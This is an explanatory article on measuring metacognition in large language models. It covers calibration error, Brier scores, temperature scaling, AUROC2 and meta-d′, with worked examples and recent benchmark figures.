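# Measuring metacognition in AI systems by calibration, selective risk and abstention

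## What does it mean for an AI system to know when it is wrong?

Metacognition is the capacity to monitor and regulate one's own thinking. Psychologists have measured it for more than a century, mostly by asking people how sure they are of an answer and then checking the answer. Since about 2023, researchers have applied the idea to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), found no agreed definition and noted that papers often use the term for little more than a model reflecting on its output and revising it. In a narrower and more useful sense, a system has metacognition if its uncertainty carries information about its mistakes.

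Suppose two systems answer the same 100 questions and each gets 20 wrong. System A assigns 80% confidence to every answer. System B assigns 97% confidence to 75 of its answers, of which 73 are right, and 30% confidence to the other 25, of which 7 are right. Someone with time to check 25 answers will catch 18 of System B's mistakes by checking the low-confidence answers, but only about 5 of System A's. System A's confidence matches its overall accuracy, but because it is the same for every answer, it doesn't help the checker find the wrong ones.

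In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) argues that a less accurate model that accurately flags its errors is often more useful than a more accurate one that doesn't. Cacioli gave 20 LLMs 524 items, asked after each answer whether the model would keep or withdraw it, and compared the withdrawal rate on wrong answers with the rate on right ones. GLM-5, from Zhipu AI, ranked first on accuracy but ninth on the gap between these rates, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked thirteenth on accuracy and second on the gap. The gap rankings need some caution because very accurate models make few errors to measure. On one task, GLM-5 missed only one of 88 items, so its withdrawal rate on errors there is based on a single answer.

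### First-order tasks and second-order judgments

Answering the questions is the first-order task, and a system's success at it is its Type-1 performance. A judgment about whether one of those answers is right is a second-order judgment. The two have different subjects: "What is the capital of Australia?" is about Australia, and "Is my answer right?" is about the answerer. An evaluator can score the second-order judgment just as strictly as the first-order one. Here are System B's 100 answers, with the labels that psychologists use, as the review *Metacognitive sensitivity and symptoms of mental disorder* sets them out:

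| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 73 (Type-2 hit) | 7 (Type-2 miss) |
| Wrong answer | 2 (Type-2 false alarm) | 18 (Type-2 correct rejection) |

Metacognitive sensitivity, or Type-2 sensitivity, is how well a system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. System B has high sensitivity, while System A has none. System A is calibrated, meaning its confidence matches its accuracy, but calibration is a different property from sensitivity.

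People can do a task well with very little insight into whether their answers are correct. *HMeta-d*, a paper on the statistics of confidence ratings, gives the example of blindsight, a condition that sometimes follows damage to the primary visual cortex. A patient may locate objects in the blind part of the visual field reasonably well and still have no idea whether any particular response was correct. Healthy people judge their own accuracy better, but still imperfectly. The early psychologist Henmon concluded that confidence and accuracy generally go together but that confidence is not a reliable guide to accuracy, and according to *How to measure metacognition*, later research has largely agreed.

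### Monitoring and control

The standard framework comes from Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, a chapter on how people manage their own learning and remembering. They split cognition into an object-level, which does the work, and a meta-level, which holds a model of the object-level. Monitoring carries information up to the meta-level, and control carries information back down to start, continue or stop something at the object-level. They compare monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Control gives the meta-level no information about the object-level, so it has to rely on monitoring, but monitoring can happen without control.

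A student learning vocabulary is monitoring when she judges that she has learned a word, and exercising control when she moves on to the next one. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, students were told to keep studying each item until they were sure they would recall it on a test, but they recalled only 49% of the items. The natural reading is that inaccurate monitoring led the students to stop too early, because they felt ready when they were not. They may also have been bored, and Nelson and Narens say that motivation needs more study.

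The opposite failure is good monitoring with no control. Nelson and Narens call this a "spylike mechanism", which has information about the system but no power over it. System B would show this failure if it had 30% confidence in an answer and submitted it anyway when a wrong answer is much worse than a blank.

There is some evidence that LLMs don't act on information about their own weaknesses. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) measured which subjects each of 16 models was weak in, then gave the models tasks whose parts drew on different subjects. With no further help, the models gave wrong answers on 60% of the parts in their weak subjects. Showing a model its own scores made no significant difference, but a separate program that enforced limits based on those scores reduced the figure to 14%. Any rule that forces models to hand parts over to a tool or a person will lower this rate, because Wang doesn't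 count a handover as a failure. The reduction is therefore less informative than the lack of a significant change when models saw their scores but were free to ignore them.

Other experiments give mixed results on whether models act on their confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering as the penalty for errors rose, even when their stated confidence implied that they should stop. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that confidence does guide whether models abstain. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) judge the evidence for control to be thinner than the evidence for monitoring.

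A model's behaviour alone doesn't always show whether it lacks monitoring or control. Five of Cacioli's models kept at least 95% of their answers, right or wrong. Cacioli calls this pattern consistent with monitoring without control, but a model with no monitoring would also behave this way. Telling the two apart requires a measure of the model's confidence that is separate from its choice to keep an answer.

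### Confidence signals and the access they need

A confidence signal is any graded quantity that an evaluator can use to predict whether an answer is right. Evaluators mostly use four kinds.

| Signal | How an evaluator gets it | What access it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Read off the probability that the model gave to its answer | The model's output probabilities, which some providers withhold |
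| Agreement across samples | Ask the same question many times and count how often the same answer comes back | Ordinary access, but many calls per question |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model to write a number or a phrase such as "fairly sure" | Ordinary access |
| Choice to answer, abstain or delegate | Offer a way out and record whether the model takes it | Ordinary access, plus rules that make the choice matter |

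An LLM writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every possible token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter it picks can serve directly as its confidence. Open questions are harder because the same answer can be worded in many ways. One workaround, called p(true), is to have the model answer, ask it in a separate prompt whether that answer is true, and use the probability it assigns to "true" as its confidence.

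The company that runs a model decides whether evaluators can see these probabilities. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, could not get them for several models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. For three smaller Claude models, Ackerman asked each question repeatedly and used the frequency of the most common answer as a substitute. To measure internal signals, such as the activity of a network's layers, evaluators need the model's weights, which the leading companies generally don't release.

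The choice to answer or pass is the crudest signal, a yes or no for each question, but it has the big advantage that the model doesn't have to write anything about how confident it is. In Ackerman's Delegate Game, inspired by tests that let animals opt out of difficult trials, a model either answers each question or hands it to a teammate, and the aim is to get as many right as possible between them.

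Studies disagree about whether LLMs recognise the limits of their knowledge. In *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, a short review of the human and machine literatures, Steyvers and Peters (2025) argue that this is partly because the studies measured different things. Explicit confidence is what a model writes when asked, and implicit confidence is what an evaluator infers from its token probabilities. Studies consistently find that implicit confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better, which suggests that models have information about their errors that they don't express in writing. In the example Steyvers and Peters plot, the early model GPT-3.5 answered multiple-choice questions, and its confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.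 The model was also consistently overconfident.

In their review, Steyvers and Peters find some surprising similarities between people and LLMs. Both tend to be overconfident. Inferring a model's confidence from agreement across its sampled answers also resembles a theory of human confidence, in which people feel sure when the candidate answers that come to mind keep agreeing. The biggest difference they describe is in how confidence judgments form. Psychologists typically think that people form a separate, second-order representation of their own first-order processing, but Steyvers and Peters doubt that LLMs do so unless a prompt or the architecture makes them.

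### What is wrong with asking the model

An LLM's account of how it reached its answer and whether it had doubts is not reliable evidence of either, though asking would be much simpler and LLMs readily answer. Developers train LLMs on a vast amount of human writing, which includes many descriptions of people's own thoughts. A model that has learned to continue such text can produce a fluent description of introspection whether or not it matches anything inside the model. Ackerman calls LLMs "almost preternaturally ill-suited to trustworthy self reports".

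Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini for a short poem about elephants and an account of its creative process. The account listed six plausible steps, the last of which included reading the poem aloud several times, though Gemini had no means of doing so. Comșa and Shanahan count a self-report as introspective only if it is accurate and the internal state it describes helped to cause it. They think models can sometimes meet this standard. In one example, Gemini correctly inferred that its sampling temperature, which controls how random its output is, was low, and that setting had shaped the text it was judging.

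Anyone could tell that the report in the elephant poem example was false without looking inside the model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case where researchers did look inside. When Claude added 36 and 59, one path in the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they produced the correct answer, 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, Claude wrongly said that it had carried the 1, the method taught in school.

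In classic experiments, people confidently gave reasons for their choices that demonstrably had not caused those choices. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) draw on these experiments to set a stricter standard for machines. A model's report about itself should depend on internal states in a way that can't be reproduced from the input alone, and it should come from a representation of the model's own processing, not just from the processing itself. They conclude that current evidence does not establish this for LLMs.

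### Data, not testimony

Stated confidence can still be useful. Nelson and Narens faced the same problem with people and treated introspective reports as "data to be explained" instead of as descriptions of the mind. They compare introspection to a telescope. An early astronomer assumes it shows the sky as it is, while a specialist in optics studies the telescope to find out where it is accurate and where it distorts.

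Someone who takes a model's "90%" as testimony concludes that the answer is probably right. Someone who treats it as data collects several hundred such figures, checks the answers, and finds out how often the model is right when it writes "90%". These two approaches can lead to opposite verdicts on the same numbers. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, imagine someone who gives 100% confidence to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. These figures are very misleading as testimony but perfect as data, because anything under 100% marks an error.

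*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, on questions that ask which legal holding (the rule a court laid down) fits a given passage. When no option was correct, the model still picked one 60% of the time, and its stated confidence in those wrong picks averaged 0.91. That figure was badly misleading at face value, but discarding every pick with a stated confidence below 0.90 cut the wrong ones to roughly the level that a separate, specialised model achieved as a veto. Finding a threshold that works, however, requires questions with known answers.

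Tests like these measure whether a system's confidence signal predicts its errors, which is a statistical fact about its outputs and not a measure of consciousness. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that a functional capacity such as metacognition could in principle exist without consciousness, although in humans the ability to "know that we know" seems bound up with conscious experience. Blindsight patients, for example, lack both the insight and the experience of seeing. Servajean and Servajean describe their approach as "strictly instrumental and outcome-oriented", and don't claim that the models they test monitor themselves rather than mimic people who do.

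We can answer two more modest questions by scoring a system's behaviour. Is its uncertainty higher when its answers are wrong, and does that uncertainty change what it does?

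## What does calibration measure, and what does it miss?

Most published tests of an LLM's confidence measure its calibration. A model is perfectly calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level, not just on average, so 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence are right, 90% of those with 90% confidence are right, and so on.

A reliability diagram shows how well calibrated a model is. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on) and plots the accuracy in each bin against its average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it mean overconfidence, and points above it mean underconfidence. The diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only a few answers.

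Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write it as

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where n is the number of answers, B<sub>m</sub> is the set of answers in bin m, acc is the share of them that are right, and conf is their average confidence. ECE is therefore the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it. Zero is the best score.

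### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 questions right. Model A gives 80% confidence to every answer, as System A did in the previous section. Model B, a new case, gives 99% to each of its 80 right answers and 90% to each of its 20 wrong ones.

All of Model A's answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 80%, so its ECE is 0. Model B's right answers have a gap of 0.01 and its wrong answers a gap of 0.90, so its ECE is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.188. Model A has a far better ECE, but its confidence can't be used to find its errors. With Model B, rejecting every answer below 95% confidence removes all the mistakes and keeps all the right answers. AUROC2, which the next section explains, measures this ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Model B has the maximum score of 1, and Model A is at chance, 0.5.

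Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, uses a similar pair of models and concludes that ECE "rewards the wrong model". That is true for someone choosing which answers to check, but someone deciding whether to use a model wants to know how often it is wrong. Model A's confidence of 80% matches its accuracy exactly, while Model B's average confidence of 97% would badly mislead them.

### The Brier score

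The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is calculated from individual answers instead of bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. A right answer at 99% confidence scores 0.0001, and a wrong one at 90% scores 0.81.

The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability and does worse with any other number. To see why, suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports q. The expected score is

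$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

If a model reports confidence q in an answer that has probability p of being correct, its expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The reported confidence affects only the last term, which is zero when q equals p. Without the squaring, the score would no longer be proper, meaning that a model could improve its expected score by misreporting its confidence. If p is 0.8, the expected absolute difference is 0.8(1 − q) + 0.2q, or 0.8 − 0.6q, which is lowest when the model reports 100%. A model can get a perfect expected calibration error (ECE) by reporting its average accuracy for every answer, even if it could tell its strong answers from its weak ones.

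In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, showed that the Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate them, group together the answers that have the same confidence.

- Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. It is a squared relative of ECE and, despite the name, lower is better.
- Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the model's overall accuracy. It is high when the confidence levels sort answers into groups that differ in accuracy.
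- Uncertainty is overall accuracy times the overall error rate. Confidence has no effect on it.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0 | 0.162 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0 | 0.160 |
| Uncertainty | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.160 | 0.162 |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.188 |

Model B's resolution is 0.8 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.2 × (0 − 0.8)² = 0.160, the maximum for a model with 80% accuracy. Its reliability term is 0.8 × (0.99 − 1)² + 0.2 × (0.90 − 0)² = 0.162, nearly all of it from the wrong answers given at 90% confidence. Sorting its answers perfectly lowers Model B's Brier score, but being far too confident in the wrong ones raises it by almost the same amount, so the score is nearly the same as that of a model that does no sorting.

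The two models' Brier scores are close only because of the numbers chosen for this example. If Model B assigned 70% confidence to its wrong answers instead of 90%, its score would fall to 0.098, and at 98% it would rise to 0.192, though the model would still identify every error in both cases. Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened. Under this rule Model B is slightly ahead (0.469 against 0.500, with lower again better). All proper rules favour honest reports, but they can rank two imperfect models differently.

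Reporting the three parts separately solves much, but not all, of this problem. Resolution can't exceed uncertainty, which depends on accuracy. The ceiling on resolution is 0.25 for a model that is right half the time and under 0.05 for one that is right 95% of the time. Low resolution may therefore mean that a model's confidence does little to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, or only that the model makes few mistakes. Cacioli similarly objects that Murphy's parts don't separate a model's knowledge from how well its confidence tracks that knowledge.

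### Temperature scaling

Miscalibration is often easy to repair. If past results show that Model B's "90%" answers are always wrong and its "99%" answers are always right, an evaluator can read 90% as 0% and 99% as 100%, which reduces Model B's Brier score to zero. Model A can't be repaired this way because it gives every answer the same confidence, and any conversion would change all of them to the same new figure.

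Guo and colleagues recommend a conversion called temperature scaling. A neural network that chooses among options first computes a raw score, or logit, for each one, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number, T, before applying softmax. A T above 1 lowers confidence by making the probabilities more even, and a T below 1 raises it. The evaluator picks the T that gives the best logarithmic score on a set of questions with known answers. On one image classifier, temperature scaling cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

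The sampling temperature from the previous section uses the same division to change which words the model writes, whereas temperature scaling changes only the confidence attached to an answer the model has already chosen.

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by the same positive number, T. This doesn't change which logit is largest, so the model's answers and accuracy stay the same. When each question has two options, confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits. Dividing by T scales every gap by the same factor, so the ranking of answers from most to least confident also stays the same. Temperature scaling therefore can't change how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones on such questions.

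When questions have more than two options, changing the temperature T can change how they rank by confidence. Suppose a model gives 60% and 40% to the options on one question, and 61%, 13%, 13% and 13% on another. At T = 2, its top-choice confidence is 55% on the first question and 42% on the second, so the first now ranks higher.

Temperature scaling works well when a model is overconfident in a fairly uniform way, which Model B is not. If its questions have two options, the best T is about 2, which turns 99% into 91% and 90% into 75%. The Brier score improves from 0.162 to 0.12, but ECE worsens from 0.188 to 0.22 because scaling also lowers the model's justified confidence in its right answers. Confidence in the wrong answers should be 0%, but no temperature can take it below 50%. Platt scaling, an older method that shifts scores as well as stretching them, could take it below 50%.

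Temperature scaling also depends on the questions used to fit the temperature, T. Guo and colleagues assume that these come from the same distribution as the questions the model will face later. In April 2025 the data company Scale AI found that OpenAI's o3 was underconfident on GSM8k, a set of school-level maths problems. A temperature fitted on GSM8k would raise the model's confidence, which would worsen calibration on hard exams where LLMs are overconfident. Changing the prompt also changed o3's calibration on GSM8k, so a calibration figure describes a model on a particular set of questions with a particular prompt.

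### Weaknesses of ECE

ECE depends on where the evaluator draws the bins. With ten equal bins, Model B's ECE is 0.188 if an answer at exactly 90% goes into the 80–90% bin. It falls to 0.172 if 90% goes into the bin above, because the model's right and wrong answers then share a bin. With five bins, they share the 80–100% bin, and ECE is also 0.172. Stated confidence often falls on a bin boundary because models favour round numbers. Cacioli cites a 2026 study by Dai in which more than 78% of responses on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three values. Wide bins can also hide errors, since overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out.

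Narrow bins have the opposite problem of holding few answers each. A perfectly calibrated model that answers ten questions at 80% confidence will get exactly eight right only 30% of the time, and ECE counts any departure, up or down, as error. If such a model's 100 answers are spread evenly over ten bins, its ECE will be about 0.10 on average. With 10,000 answers, it will be about 0.01. An ECE of 0.08 may therefore be pure noise on 100 questions but would be strong evidence of miscalibration on 10,000.

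Marking errors can also distort calibration scores. Cacioli's *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) tested two small open models on trivia questions and reported an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.089 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.112 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Cacioli later found that the automatic marker had rejected many correct answers because they came inside longer sentences. Better marking raised Mistral's accuracy by 13 percentage points and Llama's by 4. Both corrections are larger than the difference between the two ECEs, so the original scores are very weak evidence of which model is better calibrated.

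The most serious weakness of ECE, which Model A illustrates, is that a model can get a perfect score by giving its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compares several hypothetical confidence estimators for a model that is right half the time. One gives 100% to every right answer and 0% to every wrong one, and another gives 50% to everything. Both have an ECE of 0. A third gives 75% to right answers and 25% to wrong ones, which separates them perfectly, but its ECE is 0.25. Even an estimator that picks random numbers between 25% and 75% has a lower ECE than the third.

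Something similar happens with real models. Subramani and colleagues tested confidence estimators on six LLMs that had to make calls to outside software. Two simple estimators had a calibration error of 0.02, and one that used the models' internal activations had 0.06. (These figures use a version of ECE that replaces bins with smoothing.) They also scored the decisions that would result from trusting every answer with confidence above a threshold, averaged over all thresholds, with 1 as the best possible score. The activation-based estimator got 0.87 and the simple ones 0.78. Choosing by calibration error alone would therefore have meant choosing the less useful estimators, though the result calls for some caution because Subramani and colleagues designed both the decision score and the estimator that won on it.

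### From image classifiers to chatbots

Concern about calibration in modern AI goes back to 2017, when Guo and colleagues found that neural networks had become more accurate but worse calibrated. On the same set of images, a small network with a 1990s design had an ECE of 4.9%, and a much deeper modern one had 16.5%. Their explanation is that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still reduce the loss by raising the network's confidence.

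The first results for LLMs were more encouraging. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models' probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. Cacioli also credits them with establishing that LLMs can distinguish the questions they answer correctly from those they don't. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was well calibrated after its initial training on text but lost much of that calibration in post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Xiong and colleagues then found that models' stated confidence was too high. The Anthropic and OpenAI calibration results concern token probabilities rather than stated confidence, so the three results together don't show a single decline.

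### Calibration in the models of 2026

The most widely available calibration figures for current models come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by nearly 1,000 subject experts and released by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI in January 2025. Each model answers the questions and states its confidence in each answer. To calculate the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, the evaluators square the gap in each bin, average the squares and take the square root. This gives large gaps more weight than ECE does, so the figures tend to be higher. Model B has an ECE of 19% but an RMS calibration error of 40%.

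When the exam came out, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported RMS calibration errors above 70% for every model tested. Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Humanity's Last Exam*, now lists much lower errors near the top. The Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives Scale's results for named models as of 1 May 2026, and an earlier version gives those for 18 February. The last column in this table is accuracy plus calibration error. A model's average confidence can't be higher than this sum, because the RMS error is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

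| Model | Date of figures | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Upper limit on average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 1 May 2026 | 46% | 51% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 1 May 2026 | 44% | 38% | 82% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 1 May 2026 | 41% | 50% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 1 May 2026 | 36% | 47% | 83% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 1 May 2026 | 24% | 67% | 91% |
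| Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking (Anthropic) | 18 February 2026 | 34% | 46% | 80% |
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 18 February 2026 | 32% | 49% | 81% |

These errors are still large, and the improvement since 2025 may have little to do with better confidence estimates. A model that wrote "90%" after every answer would have a calibration error of 82% if it got 8% of the questions right, and 44% if it got 46% right. That drop is roughly the same as the one on the leaderboard, so rising accuracy could produce most of the improvement even if models' stated confidence had not changed.

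At least one model has done better than that. The second entry on Scale Labs' leaderboard, last dated 17 September 2026, has an accuracy of 46.5% and a calibration error of 20%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has almost the same accuracy but a calibration error of 51%. The top entry has an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39%. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5, one of the newest models on the list, has an accuracy of 46.1%, but the leaderboard doesn't report its calibration error.

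Two features of the exam probably make models look more overconfident than they are in ordinary use. First, the exam includes only questions that several leading models of the time got wrong or, for multiple-choice questions, answered no better than chance. A model that is well calibrated on ordinary exam questions will tend to be overconfident on questions chosen because models get them wrong. This affects the models of 2024 and early 2025 most, since the questions were filtered using their answers. Second, some official answers are wrong, so a confident correct answer can count as a confident mistake. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that around 30% of answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, and the exam's makers partly replicated this finding. Neither problem easily explains a difference as large as 20% versus 51% between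 two models with the same accuracy.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a safety ranking, the Risk Index, that averages six tests of high-risk behaviour, including miscalibration on Humanity's Last Exam. A developer could bring the miscalibration score close to zero by training a model with 46% accuracy to write "46%" after every answer.

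## How can knowing one's errors be separated from being good at the task?

Measures of metacognitive sensitivity avoid the main weakness of calibration scores, but most of them rise when a model gets better at the task, even if it has learned nothing new about its own mistakes. In 1984 the psychologist Thomas Nelson asked for measures with no "built-in relation" to performance, and *How to measure metacognition* starts from this demand. The best-known attempt to meet it comes from signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s for problems such as spotting aircraft on a radar screen.

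### Hits, false alarms and d′

Suppose a model has to classify sentences as positive or negative in tone, and half are of each kind. Signal detection theory assumes that each sentence gives the model evidence in the form of a single number x, with higher values pointing towards "positive". Positive sentences produce higher values on average, but the values vary within each group, forming two overlapping bell curves. The model answers "positive" whenever x is above a cutoff, called the criterion. Because the curves overlap, every cutoff produces some mistakes.

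An evaluator sees only the answers, but two proportions are enough to work out the rest. The hit rate, H, is the share of positive sentences that the model calls positive. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of negative sentences that it calls positive. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl[z(H) + z(F)\bigr]$$

The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the centre of a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The formulas assume that both curves have a standard deviation of 1, with centres at +d′/2 and −d′/2. The hit rate is the proportion of the positive curve that lies above c, so z(H) is d′/2 − c. Likewise, z(F) is −d′/2 − c. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) gives d′, the distance between the two centres, and adding them gives −2c.

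| Model | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 84% | 16% | 84% | 2 | 0 |
| Reluctant to answer "positive" | 69% | 7% | 81% | 2 | 0.5 |

These two models are equally good at telling the sentences apart. The second is less accurate only because its criterion is off-centre, which does not affect d′. Servajean and Servajean also use shifts in c to test whether warnings about risk make models more cautious. A later section covers this test.

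### Detecting one's own right answers

The same method works on a model's confidence. The thing to detect is now a right answer, and high confidence counts as detecting one. The Type-2 hit rate is the share of right answers that get high confidence, and the Type-2 false alarm rate is the share of wrong answers that do. For System B in the first section, these rates are 91% (73 of 80) and 10% (2 of 20).

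When confidence has many levels, the evaluator has to decide what counts as high. The Type-2 receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve avoids this choice by plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. At a very strict threshold, no answer counts as high-confidence and both rates are 0. As the threshold falls, both rise to 100%. The curve is a straight diagonal if confidence carries no information about whether answers are correct, because the rates rise together, and it bows upwards if confidence is informative, because the hit rate rises faster.

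AUROC2, the area under this curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. System B scores 0.91, and the 78% for GPT-3.5 in the first section was also an AUROC2. AUROC2 depends only on the order of the confidence values, so Model B in the previous section got a perfect score despite its overconfidence.

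### Why AUROC2 misleads on its own

An ideal observer uses all its evidence both to answer and to judge its answer. Its criterion is at 0, and its confidence grows with the distance between x and the criterion. Even so, its AUROC2 depends on how hard the task is.

The exact value takes only a few steps to work out. Let p be the observer's accuracy, which is Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the reverse of z and turns distances back into proportions. Now draw one positive and one negative sentence at random. The positive one produces the higher evidence with probability Φ(d′/√2), and this can happen in three ways:

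- The positive sentence falls above 0 and the negative one below it. Both answers are right, which has probability p².
- Both fall above 0, with the positive sentence further out. The answer to the positive sentence is right and more confident, and the answer to the negative one is wrong.
- Both fall below 0, with the negative sentence further out. The answer to the negative sentence is right and more confident, and the answer to the positive one is wrong.

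So the probability of getting one right answer and one wrong answer, with more confidence in the right one, is Φ(d′/√2) − p². The probability of getting one right and one wrong answer at all is 2p(1 − p). Dividing gives

$$\mathrm{AUROC2}_{\text{ideal}} = \frac{\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2}) - p^2}{2p(1-p)}$$

| d′ | Accuracy | AUROC2 of an ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

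These observers all make full use of the information they have, so the difference comes from the kind of mistakes they make. When the curves are far apart, nearly all errors come from evidence close to the criterion, where confidence is low. When the curves overlap heavily, a fair number of errors come from strong but misleading evidence, and even an observer with perfect insight could not flag them.

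An observer with a d′ of 2 and an AUROC2 of 0.70 scores higher than the ideal observer with a d′ of 1, but makes worse use of the information it has. Comparing only their AUROC2 scores would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about which one knows its errors better.

Putting the Type-2 hit and false alarm rates into the formula for d′ gives a "Type-2 d′" that changes with the observer's standard for high confidence. Barrett, Dienes and Seth (2013) explain why in *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models*. The formula assumes two bell curves, but once a criterion has divided the evidence into right and wrong answers, the distributions for each are no longer bell-shaped. For an ideal observer with a d′ of 2, Type-2 d′ is about 1.1 if high confidence starts half a standard deviation from the criterion and about 1.5 if it starts two standard deviations away, even though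 the observer's knowledge of its errors is the same in both cases.

### Deriving meta-d′ and M-ratio

Meta-d′ is found by reading the table above in reverse, from AUROC2 to d′. If an observer has a d′ of 2 but an AUROC2 of 0.70, its confidence ratings are only as good as those of an ideal observer with a d′ of about 1.25. Its meta-d′ is therefore about 1.25, and its M-ratio, meta-d′ divided by d′, is about 0.63.

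*Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data* (Maniscalco and Lau, 2014) gives the complete derivation of the measure, which Maniscalco and Lau introduced in 2012. The full method doesn't use AUROC2, because reducing the ratings to an area loses detail.

They start by adding confidence thresholds to the model of the first-order task. An observer that answers "positive" whenever x is above c reports high confidence in that answer whenever x is also above a second, higher cutoff, c₂. The Type-2 rates for "positive" answers follow from the areas under the two curves:

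$$\mathrm{HR}_2 = \frac{1-\Phi(c_2 - d'/2)}{1-\Phi(c - d'/2)}, \qquad \mathrm{FAR}_2 = \frac{1-\Phi(c_2 + d'/2)}{1-\Phi(c + d'/2)}$$

If d′ is 2, c is 0 and c₂ is 1, the Type-2 hit rate is 0.50/0.84, or 59%, and the Type-2 false alarm rate is 0.023/0.159, or 14%. "Negative" answers have a matching pair of formulas with a cutoff below c. A five-point rating scale needs four such cutoffs on each side.

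Once d′ and c are known, sliding c₂ up and down traces out the entire Type-2 ROC curve for each answer. First-order performance therefore fixes how good an ideal observer's confidence can be. Maniscalco and Lau turn this around and ask which d′ would have produced the confidence ratings that the evaluator actually collected. The procedure has four steps:

1. Calculate d′ and c from the answers alone, ignoring confidence.
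2. Count how often the observer gave each rating, separately for each combination of stimulus and answer.
3. Search for the d′ and confidence cutoffs under which those counts are most probable. That d′ is meta-d′.
4. Divide meta-d′ by d′ to get the M-ratio.

In symbols, the third step maximises

$$\sum_{y,s,r} n(y,s,r)\,\log P_\theta(y \mid s, r)$$

where n(y, s, r) is the number of times that rating y came with stimulus s and answer r, and P<sub>θ</sub> is the probability of that rating under the candidate values θ.

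The search also needs a rule for the criterion, because otherwise it could fit poor ratings by moving the criterion. Maniscalco and Lau hold c/d′ constant. Suppose d′ is 3 and c is 1. The two centres are at −1.5 and 1.5, and the criterion lies between them. If the search tries a d′ of 1, the centres move to −0.5 and 0.5, and a criterion still at 1 would lie beyond both. Keeping the ratio at one third moves the criterion to 0.33, which preserves its position relative to the centres.

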